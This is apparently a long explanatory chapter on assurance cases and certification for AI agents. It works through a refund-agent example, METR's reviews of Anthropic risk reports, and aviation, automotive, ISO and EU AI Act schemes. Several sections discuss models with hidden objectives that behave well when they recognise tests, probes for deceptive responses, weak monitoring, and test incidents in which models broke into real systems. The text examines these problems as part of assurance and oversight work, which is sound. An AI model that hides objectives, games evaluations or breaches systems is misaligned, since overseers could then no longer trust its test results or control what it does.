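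Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, has separate shapes for claims, evidence, assumptions and the strategy that connects them. Farrell and colleagues report that the team behind the pipe-following underwater vehicle used the notation to break down the vehicle's main goal. The team also drew bowtie diagrams, which place a hazard in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other.

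Engineers call a reason for doubt a defeater. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (Britto, 2026) cites 2012 work by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, who distinguished doubts about the claim, the evidence and the step from evidence to claim. Suppose a company claims that its agent never pays more than €200, and cites a test of the payment tool. A bank record of a €240 payment would contradict the claim. If the testers used last year's version of the tool, the evidence would be unsound. If the agent can also issue gift vouchers, the test could be sound and still not support the claim.

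### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed the danger of fuel reaching a very hot pipe. Many hazards were still open when the manufacturer handed over its work. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for over 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

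Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the method itself encourages this mistake through confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't. Leveson wanted analysts to look for ways the system could cause harm instead. She also pointed out that there was little evidence on whether safety cases improve safety.

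Both criticisms are sound, but they aren't reasons to go back to a list of objectives. Such a list also depends on an argument that meeting the objectives is enough, and Holloway and Graydon often couldn't find such an argument for aircraft software. A critic can at least challenge a written argument. The Nimrod review is a good reason to pay someone to do that, and to treat a case that lists no doubts as unfinished.

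### Adapting the method to machine learning

Researchers at the University of York have adapted safety cases to AI. AMLAS, from 2021, covers a single machine-learning component, such as the part of a car that detects pedestrians. Its six stages run from scoping and safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. Each stage comes with a template for the argument and a list of the evidence it needs. SACE, from 2022, covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings, including what it does when it leaves its operational design domain.

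The 2025 BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) extends the approach to general-purpose AI. A balanced case weighs safety against other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the social and technical arguments. A grounded case follows established safety practice, such as requiring more evidence where the risk is greater.

AMLAS is hard to apply to most agents because it requires evidence about the training data and how the model learned from it. A company that rents a language model lacks this evidence. It can follow SACE for the system around the model, but for the model itself it must rely on its own trials and whatever the supplier discloses.

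### A case for a refund agent

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a day. The agent reads the customer's message, any photographs and the order record. It then pays a refund, refuses one or refers the request to a member of staff. The retailer rents the model. The top claim of its assurance case is:

> Version 1 of the refund agent is acceptable for unattended use on requests in English or Spanish about orders from the retailer's own shop.

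"Acceptable" is too vague to test, so the retailer divides it into claims that evidence could support or refute. A "wrong refund" here means paying a refund that isn't due, refusing one that is, or paying the wrong amount.

| Claim | Main evidence | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No order receives more than €200 in refunds | Proof and tests of a rule in the harness | The agent may have another way to give customers money |
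| Fewer than one request in 1,000 ends in a wrong refund | 3,000 trials without an error | The trials may not resemble real requests |
| The model has no hidden objective | Tests of its behaviour | The model may behave differently when it recognises a test |

### The cap on refunds

The cap depends on ordinary code. If the harness checked each refund separately, the agent could pay €150 twice for the same order. The harness therefore has to keep a running total. If *R* is the amount already refunded on an order and *r* is the new refund, the harness pays only if

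*r* > 0 and *R* + *r* ≤ 200

The first condition matters because a "refund" of −€100 would lower the total and make room for another €100. The harness also has to check the total and record the payment in a single transaction. Otherwise, it could check two simultaneous requests while *R* is still zero.

Engineers can prove that the code follows this rule for every possible amount, whatever the model outputs. The proof doesn't cover other routes to the same result, such as vouchers or free replacements. The retailer needs a list of every tool the agent can use, and tests to confirm that the payment service rejects requests from anything except the harness.

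This is the best-supported claim in the case, but it doesn't rule out a large loss. An agent that paid €200 on every request would cost the retailer €2 million in a day without exceeding the cap.

### The error rate

By the 3/*n* rule, the retailer needs about 3,000 independent trials without an error to support a claim that its agent's error rate is below one in 1,000. At a rate of one in 1,000, the agent would still make ten errors a day, or 3,650 a year. Whether this is acceptable is a business and ethical decision that depends on how easily customers can get an error corrected.

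The test is also hard to pass, even for an agent that satisfies the claim. An agent that makes one error in 2,000 requests has half the error rate the claim allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. Even an agent with a tenth of the allowed error rate would fail about a quarter of the time. A developer whose agent fails might be tempted to make a small change and retest until it passes. The case should therefore report every attempt, since passing on the fifth try is much weaker evidence than passing on the first.

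The trials have to be independent. If the testers ran 300 requests ten times each, and the agent always did the same thing with the same request, they would have only 300 useful trials and a bound of 1%.

An average error rate can also hide poor service to one group of customers. Suppose 5% of requests are in Spanish. A representative set of 3,000 trials would include 150 of them, enough to show only that the error rate for Spanish speakers is below 2%. At a 2% rate, they could suffer all ten of the day's errors. To support the same bound for Spanish speakers as for customers overall, the retailer would need 3,000 trials in Spanish.

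An agent could also satisfy the claim by referring every request to staff, because a referral doesn't count as a wrong refund. The retailer needs to add a limit on referrals, such as 10% of requests.

After release, staff can keep collecting evidence by reviewing 200 random decisions a day. At the claimed rate, they would find an error about once every five days. If the rate rose to 1%, they would have an 87% chance of finding at least one error on the first day, assuming they recognise errors when they see them.

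### Where the principles conflict

The retailer would like the agent to learn from experience. After a week of complaints about one courier, the agent might remember that the courier often loses parcels and start accepting customers' reports of missing deliveries without further proof. That may be sensible, but the 3,000 trials tested an agent without this memory, so they would need to be repeated. If a reviewer needs five minutes to check each trial, checking them all again would take 250 hours. If the memory changed every week, the retailer would need six or seven full-time reviewers to keep its evidence up to date.

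Britto proposes that an agent's authority should shrink automatically when its evidence stops being valid, and expand again when developers restore that evidence. After a memory update, for example, the refund agent could prepare refunds for staff to approve until the updated agent passes a comparison with the previous version. This is better than banning memory or ignoring its effect on the evidence, though Britto presents the idea as part of a research agenda and hasn't built the system.

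Sending more refunds to staff can mean catching fewer errors, because people review less carefully when they have more to approve. Suppose five of the day's ten errors are among the 400 largest refunds, and three of those five are among the 20 that look most unusual. A reviewer who sees only the 20 might catch 60% of the errors among them, or 1.8 a day. If the same reviewer had to approve all 400 and caught only 10% of the errors, the total would fall to 0.5 a day. These catch rates are invented, but Anthropic found a decline of this kind in its experiment with planted commands.

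Explainability can conflict with resilience. A customer whose request the agent refuses deserves a reason, but a dishonest customer who is told "the photograph's date is earlier than the delivery" learns what to change next time. The retailer could give the full reason to a staff member who handles appeals and a less detailed one to the customer. This makes the decision harder to contest, so the assurance case should record why the retailer chose security over openness here.

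An assurance case can show which claims a choice would weaken, but it can't settle these conflicts. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields that included banking, defence and car making. They propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that trustworthiness depends on the fit between an agent's authority and the safeguards that support it. In their view, too much authority makes an agent dangerous and too little creates needless friction. The refund example fits this hypothesis, because the same memory update would be harmless in an agent that only drafts replies.

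### The claim that the model has no hidden objective

A hidden objective is an undisclosed aim that a model pursues and that its developers didn't intend. For example, training that rewarded high satisfaction scores might have taught the refund agent's model to pay doubtful claims from customers who threaten a bad review. If the model can also recognise tests, it might follow the refund policy whenever it detects one.

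*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no amount of testing can rule this out. Tests record what a model does, and a model that hides an objective during tests produces the same record as one that never had it.

The argument is easier to assess with numbers. Let π be the probability, before testing, that the model has a hidden objective. Let *h* be the probability that a model with such an objective would pass every test, and assume that a model without one always passes. After a clean set of tests, the probability of a hidden objective is

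π*h* / (π*h* + 1 − π)

If π is 2% and the model hides its objective perfectly, *h* is 1 and the probability stays at 2% however many tests the model passes. If only one in ten models with a hidden objective would pass, the probability falls to about 0.2%. Seth and Sankarapu are therefore right about a model that hides its objective perfectly, but tests still provide evidence about one that sometimes reveals it. However, nobody knows *h* for an undiscovered objective.

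The retailer can try to lower *h* by replaying real requests, so that its tests look like ordinary work. It can also have staff review live decisions, chosen at random after they are made, so that the model can't know in advance which ones to behave well on. These reviews wouldn't catch an objective that stays dormant until some future event, such as a particular date.

Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for showing that a model has a certain ability, or that its bias stays within stated limits. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim, though the claim may still be true.

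### What internal measurements add

If the two models can't be distinguished by their behaviour, measurements of their internals might distinguish them. Seth and Sankarapu cite three results. In the first, a probe on a model's activations caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In the second, internal signs that reasoning models intended to refuse a request dropped sharply partway through their reasoning, before they wrote the answer. In the third, teams competed blind to find an objective that researchers had planted in a model, and those with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the model's data.

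These results show that useful evidence exists inside models, but none of them would establish the retailer's claim. At 10,000 requests a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means about 100 false alarms. If five responses were deceptive, the probe would probably catch nearly all of them, and staff could manage to review the roughly 105 flagged responses to find them. But the probe detects a kind of deception that researchers already had examples of, and the retailer can't see the activations of a model it rents. The losing team in the contest also lacked data as well as tools, so the tools may not explain all of the difference.

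Some people argue that better behavioural tests, organised in a safety case, should be enough, as they are for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they operate in. Others object that internal methods are too immature. Seth and Sankarapu largely agree, so they propose a voluntary trial rather than a legal requirement.

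They regard another objection as the strongest. A probe can give reliable readings without measuring the thing that drives the model's behaviour, so regulators might replace one kind of fragile evidence with another that looks more scientific. Their answer is to combine three methods:

- a probe that predicts the behaviour from the model's activations
- activation patching, in which researchers replace some activations and see whether the behaviour changes
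- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to see whether the internal pattern appeared during that training

An independent verifier would repeat all three on secure hardware, against pass marks fixed in advance, and publish the result even if it was a failure. Agreement among the three would be better evidence than any one of them alone, though all three could still pick up the same misleading pattern. Seth and Sankarapu think the probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set isn't feasible for the largest models.

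The proposed trial also has a narrower aim than the argument for it. It covers only claims that a verifier can check on a set of test cases, such as "the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons". "The model has no hidden objective" is not such a claim, so a model could pass the trial without anyone testing the claim that motivated it. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if evaluators began to catch hidden objectives routinely from behaviour alone, or if internal methods turned out to be no better at catching them.

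The last objection is the most useful to the retailer. Researchers who work on AI control design safeguards that limit the harm a model can do even if it has bad aims. Seth and Sankarapu reply that this answers a different question, because some laws ask about the model itself. But the retailer is free to change the question. It can drop the claim about hidden objectives and replace it with this one:

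> Whatever the model's aims, the agent cannot pay out more than €200,000 in a day.

If refunds normally come to €150,000 a day, the harness would stop a model with a hidden objective well before it cost the retailer €2 million. But the limit would hold up legitimate refunds in the rush after Christmas unless staff took over. It also doesn't help customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, so the retailer needs to review refusals at random and let customers appeal to a person. Even so, engineers can verify the new claim but not the old one.

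### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A company that develops powerful models, however, has to consider that they might evade its safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is close to an assurance case on this subject, and argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. The company had rated the same risk "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

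One of the argument's eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. Another is that they are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic hasn't noticed. Four lines of evidence support the second claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. The report's section on limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

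Anthropic concludes only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" from each of these four lines alone. Combining these conclusions into "very unlikely" is reasonable only if no common cause could make several of the lines misleading at once. A model's ability to recognise tests could be such a cause, since it might have distorted the tests of earlier models as well as current ones.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would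 detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The disagreement about why the risk is low matters more than the agreement that it is low. Good safeguards may keep the risk low as models improve, but an argument that relies on current models being unable to do much harm no longer holds for more capable ones.

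Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, so the right seems to have done little harm in this case. The arrangement is still a poor one to rely on, because readers would never learn of a vetoed review.

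An earlier review shows how much such judgements can depend on experience in use. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", although it found several supporting claims weak and worried that the model's awareness of being tested had distorted the results. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This resembles the reasoning that misled the Nimrod's assessors, but METR stated how much it relied on the record, so readers can give that evidence less weight.

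Giving a reviewer more access doesn't always let the public check more. For a November review of the risk that AI speeds up AI research, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Outsiders still have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see, which makes the argument fragile for them in Seth and Sankarapu's sense.

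Preparing material for outside reviewers can also expose errors. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff preparing material for METR later came across a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

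Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first stage flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is much better evidence of absence than the first search, but it still depends on how reliably the scan detects incidents. A scan that caught only 47% of incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four, so that result alone can't rule out a detection rate that low. The scan's designers also knew about the four incidents, which made the test slightly easier. To support a detection rate of 95%, Anthropic could plant 59 realistic incidents among the transcripts without telling the designers what they looked like. The scan would have to find all 59.

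## Standards and certification schemes for agents

Few companies that buy an agent can commission an outside review like METR's. With certification, an examiner would check the agent once and every buyer could rely on the result. But a certificate on a supplier's website may cover only how the developer builds software or how the company manages its AI work in general, not the agent itself. Buyers need to know what the certificate covers, what evidence the examiner accepted, and who made the decision.

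### Aviation starts with models that don't change

DO-178C isn't enough for a neural network, because its developers don't write the network's behaviour as requirements and code. Since 2019, the standards bodies SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe have worked on a companion standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It adds "learning assurance", which is evidence about the training data, the training process and the resulting model.

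According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on that year's draft of the aviation standard, the first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in use. Developers still begin with a hazard analysis, and they can't use the standard for anything above Level C, so a neural network could advise a pilot but not control a thrust reverser. The language model in a typical agent is out of scope whatever its hazards, because developers train it mostly on unlabelled text and then by reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue.

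Even this limited standard is late. SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its June 2026 target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

The FAA has started with individual applications instead. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes one from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operational design domain and its training, along with test results. The FAA accepted this kind of evidence as a way to comply with its rules.

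Collins deliberately chose an easy case. The pilot can ignore the recommendation, so the function is Level D, and DO-178C requires no code coverage at that level. That makes approval easier because code coverage means little for a neural network. The FAA separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and its first approvals are for learned AI.

### The European regulator's proposals

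EASA, the European aviation regulator, published proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2). Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the rules leave generative models, including language models, for later. They also exclude systems that keep learning in use and systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone regulation site 120magl.

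If the refund agent were an aviation system, it would fall under Level 3, advanced automation, because it works unattended. EASA explored that level in a June 2026 concept paper, which is not a rule. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses to comments on the November proposal. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

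The evidence EASA wants would also be useful for agents. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists proof of performance within a declared operational domain, robustness tests, representative data, configuration control and monitoring in use. EASA adds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", which is consistent with Anthropic's experiment on approval prompts.

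EASA's earlier guidance calls for a generalisation bound, a limit on how badly a model might perform on data it hasn't seen, which is hard to establish for agents. If a runway detector misreads 100 of 10,000 independent test images, its error rate on further images of the same kind is below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. Engineers can define "the same kind" fairly exactly for pictures of runways in daylight, but not for every email a customer might write to an agent.

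Agents could still enter aviation as engineering tools. EASA suggests that a tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, and that otherwise it should meet a standard that matches the risk. A coding agent could therefore write aircraft software that engineers verify under DO-178C, and the authority would approve the software, not the agent. This is the most practical route for now, although it saves less work than it seems to because people still have to verify the software.

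### Cars and industrial machinery

ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification published in 2024, extends car safety engineering to AI. ISO can publish this type of document faster than a full standard. Developers set safety requirements for the AI component, show that the training data suit those requirements, test the component and build an argument that it is safe enough. The approach works best for components such as pedestrian detectors, which engineers train before the car goes on sale. Engineers then monitor the component and take each retrained version back through the safety process, so each approval applies to a fixed model.

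ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, gives advice on AI in safety functions of all kinds. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** developers can meet existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** they can't meet those standards in full, but additional methods can make up the difference.
- **Class III:** no known methods are enough.

A language model that made safety decisions by itself would probably belong in Class III today. But the report also considers how engineers use the technology, including cases where they separate it from the safety function so that it can't interfere. For example, an agent could help run a chemical plant if a conventional controller handled emergency shutdowns and the agent had no access to that controller. The Simplex architecture is based on similar reasoning.

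Nobody can certify a product against ISO/IEC TR 5469 because it is a technical report and contains no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to include requirements.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case instead of a fixed set of methods. Developers must address a long list of topics, but they choose their own evidence, and an independent assessor reviews the result. The model doesn't have to stay fixed, because developers must revise the safety case when the vehicle or its surroundings change. They also track measurements that could show that an assumption is false. For the refund agent, one such measurement might be the share of refusals that customers successfully appeal.

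Of these safety standards, UL 4600 would be the easiest to adapt to office agents, although many of its topics are specific to vehicles. It doesn't set an acceptable failure rate, so two conforming products could differ greatly in how often they fail. A buyer would have to read the safety case as well as the certificate.

### What a management certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must have a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and correct problems found in its own audits. An outside certification body reviews the documents, interviews staff and checks that staff follow the procedures. Certificates usually last three years, with yearly follow-up audits.

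Suppose the retailer earns this certificate, and its refund agent then decides 5% of requests wrongly. The certificate could still be valid if the retailer had assessed the risk, recorded the errors and started to correct them. An auditor can find that a company has no process for testing agents, but doesn't have to confirm that any agent passed a particular test.

Certification is useful evidence about a supplier, since a company that can't list its agents is unlikely to control them, but it is weak evidence about the product. A buyer should check which part of the company the certificate covers and ask for the agent's own test results.

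### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their use. It classifies AI as high-risk for uses such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit, and serving as a safety component of certain products. The Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them.

Three of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are directly relevant to agents. Article 12 requires systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also covers systems that keep learning after deployment, and requires their developers to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs become later inputs.

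Article 14 also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers caught, awareness is unlikely to be enough. The article doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many harmful actions the overseers stop.

Whether these duties apply to an agent depends on its task. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, while an agent that ranks job applicants is. A general office agent could do both kinds of work. If a company gives such an agent a high-risk task that its developer didn't intend, the company can take on the developer's legal duties, perhaps without realising it.

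Most duties for high-risk AI were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery.

One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, which give developers who follow them a legal presumption that their systems meet the corresponding requirements. Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). By October 2026 they had finished only one standard, EN 18286, and were still developing the rest.

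CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a standard for quality management systems in organisations that provide AI. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the standard appeared in July and that developers could rely on it for the legal presumption from 14 October, when the European Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Because the only harmonised standard covers the organisation, developers can still show that they meet the duties on logging, oversight and accuracy, but they have to make that argument themselves.

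The hurry to finish the other standards could affect their quality. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows a standard to skip its final vote if the public consultation goes well, and leaves comments from that consultation for the next version. Developers might so have to work with faults that reviewers already pointed out. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the drafting process was still under scrutiny on 27 November.

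### Schemes written for agents

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It mainly covers security, identity and how agents from different companies can work together. The NIST centre in charge says it aims for agents to be "widely adopted with confidence", according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The initiative began with consultations, including a request for information about agents' security risks.

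NIST's guidance won't be binding, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects it could influence what large customers and financial regulators demand. Pillsbury also lists testing, evaluation and assurance among the guidance's likely subjects, so NIST's initiative could eventually supply methods for certifiers.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework specifically for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data, make named people accountable, require approval at important points, and test whole workflows as well as single answers. The advice is sound, but it is voluntary and no outside body checks compliance. A supplier that claims to follow the framework should be able to produce the test results.

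AIUC-1 is a certifiable standard launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An independent auditor reviews the supplier's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or exceed its limits. The certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests at least every three months.

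Repeated testing is clearly better than a single examination, but a supplier that updates its agent every month could release two versions between rounds of tests. Linking certification to insurance gives the insurer a reason to want strict audits, because it loses money when a certified agent fails. However, a company that sells both certificates and insurance also gains customers when more agents pass. Published failure rates for certified and uncertified agents would help buyers judge which incentive is stronger.

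The UN's International Telecommunication Union set up a focus group on agents in July 2026. *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group will develop ways to make agents identifiable, keep them within limits and hold them accountable to the people they act for. The agency uses focus groups to gather experts before it writes a formal standard, so any certificate based on this work is probably years away.

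### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What it examines | Evidence | Who decides | Does it reach agents? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Product and process | Hazard analysis, data, training records and tests | Aviation authority | No, only fixed models trained on labelled examples | Draft |
| EASA's proposed rules | Product and process | Performance in a stated domain, data, human factors and ethics | Aviation authority | Not yet, because generative models come later | Proposal |
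| ISO/PAS 8800 | Product and process | Safety argument for an AI component | Car maker, often with an outside assessor | Barely, since it is for vehicle components | Published |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Nothing, as it only gives advice | None required | Nobody | Only as a technology to keep away from safety functions | Published; TS 22440 is to add requirements |
| UL 4600 | Product | Safety case | Developer and independent assessor | Driverless vehicles, though the method would transfer | Published |
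| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | Policies, risk assessments and audits | Certification body | Only through the company's management of them | In use |
| EU AI Act | Product and the provider's quality system | Technical documents, tests and logs | Provider for many uses, otherwise an outside body | Yes, for high-risk uses | High-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| US AI Agent Standards Initiative | Nothing yet | Not settled | Nobody yet | Yes | Early, non-binding work |
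| Singapore's framework | Nothing, as it only gives advice | The organisation's own tests and records | The organisation itself | Yes | Published |
| AIUC-1 | Product and the supplier's controls | Audit and repeated technical tests | Independent auditor | Yes | In use |
| UN focus group | Nothing yet | Not settled | Nobody yet | Yes | Work before any standard |

AIUC-1 is the only scheme in the table that was made for agents and already issues certificates. The safety standards are much stricter, partly because they exclude the features that make agents useful, such as open-ended inputs and learning from experience.

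### The case for certifying agents now

Companies are already using agents, whether or not a good standard exists. Constantin reports that many organisations can't say how many agents they run or what each one may do. Even a basic certificate would help if it required organisations to list their agents and the permissions of each.

Certification could help careful suppliers. A buyer can't easily tell an agent with tested spending limits from one whose supplier merely promises them, so a careless supplier that charges less may win the contract. A trustworthy certificate would give suppliers a commercial reason to do the testing.

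Al-Refai and colleagues argue that different industries could share most of the work on standards and certification. They compared agents in power systems, vehicles and robotics, high-performance computing, and communication networks, and found the same gaps in each field under different names. They want a common framework with grades, like the integrity levels used in aviation and cars.

However, the gaps identified in the survey include a lack of standard tests for trustworthiness, weak safety guarantees in changed or hostile conditions, and poor human oversight. A certifier would need solutions to at least some of these before it could award a high grade, so the survey supports developing certification more than it supports issuing demanding certificates now.

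### The case that certification is premature

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK. They contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The roadmap suggests that this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, growing about 30% a year, if the barriers to wider use of AI come down. Independent firms, however, make up a relatively small part of the market.

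One of the four problems the roadmap identifies is that the quality of assurance is uncertain because standards are still developing. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, existing certifications for AI assurance also lacked accreditation from the UK Accreditation Service, the national body that checks whether certifiers are competent. A company could therefore hire an assessor without a reliable way to check the assessor's competence.

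The second problem is that assurance firms struggle to find people who understand machine learning, law, ethics, data governance and technical standards. A team can combine these skills, but that makes each assessment more expensive, which is hard on small suppliers.

Assessors also need information that suppliers may not want to share. The law firm Wiggin (2025) describes plans to decide what access assessors need, which may include technical ways to examine a system. Access is harder to get for agents than for many other products, because the company selling the agent often rents the model from another developer and can't show an assessor how that developer trained it. METR needed extensive private data to review Anthropic, and few assessors could negotiate that much access.

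The last problem is that AI changes quickly, so assessors need new methods to keep up. The government promised a fund to develop them, along with a skills framework and a group of organisations to work towards a recognised AI assurance profession. The administration that made these promises left office in 2026, and its successor may not keep them, though any government would face the same problems.

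An examination before release can't provide lasting assurance about an agent, because its memory and model may change afterwards. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, recommends assurance throughout a system's life and better access for outside assessors after release.

Some security specialists doubt that standards are the main need. Gunter Ollmann, of the security company Cobalt Labs, told SiliconANGLE that "standards alone will not prevent abuse" and called for continuous testing and simulated attacks as well. Cobalt sells security services, so it would benefit if companies followed this advice, but the test incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI support it, because a written rule requiring isolated test environments would not have revealed the open connection.

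### How much a certificate could tell a buyer

A weak certificate may tell buyers less than they expect. Suppose 80% of the agents on the market are good enough for a certain job. A scheme passes 95% of the good agents, but its tests are easy and 60% of the bad ones pass too. The share of certified agents that are good enough is

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86

The certificate raises a buyer's confidence only from 80% to 86%. If buyers treat it as proof and stop doing their own tests, they could be worse off than before. A scheme that passed only 10% of bad agents would raise that confidence to about 97%.

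A certification body could measure how often faulty agents pass by submitting agents with planted faults to its own auditors. One such agent might exceed its refund limit when a customer asks in a particular way. If most of these agents passed, the scheme would be premature, however detailed its requirements.

A certifier can also make a narrower claim. Existing methods already support statements about the harness, such as limits on payments, permission checks and the completeness of logs. An honest certificate for the refund agent might read:

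> The auditor found no way to make version 1 of this agent refund more than €200 on one order. The result applies only to the listed tools and becomes invalid if the retailer changes the harness or any tool.

A certificate for a limit that holds whatever the model does would remain valid if the model changed. A certificate for the agent's error rate would apply only to the model tested, and should also state the number of trials, the kinds of request and any earlier failed attempts.

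Certifying such limits today seems reasonable, because buyers need the evidence and auditors know how to check it. Certifying that an agent is "safe" or "trustworthy" in general is premature, because an auditor would need an agreed definition of those words, access to the model, and a way to keep the result current as the agent changes.
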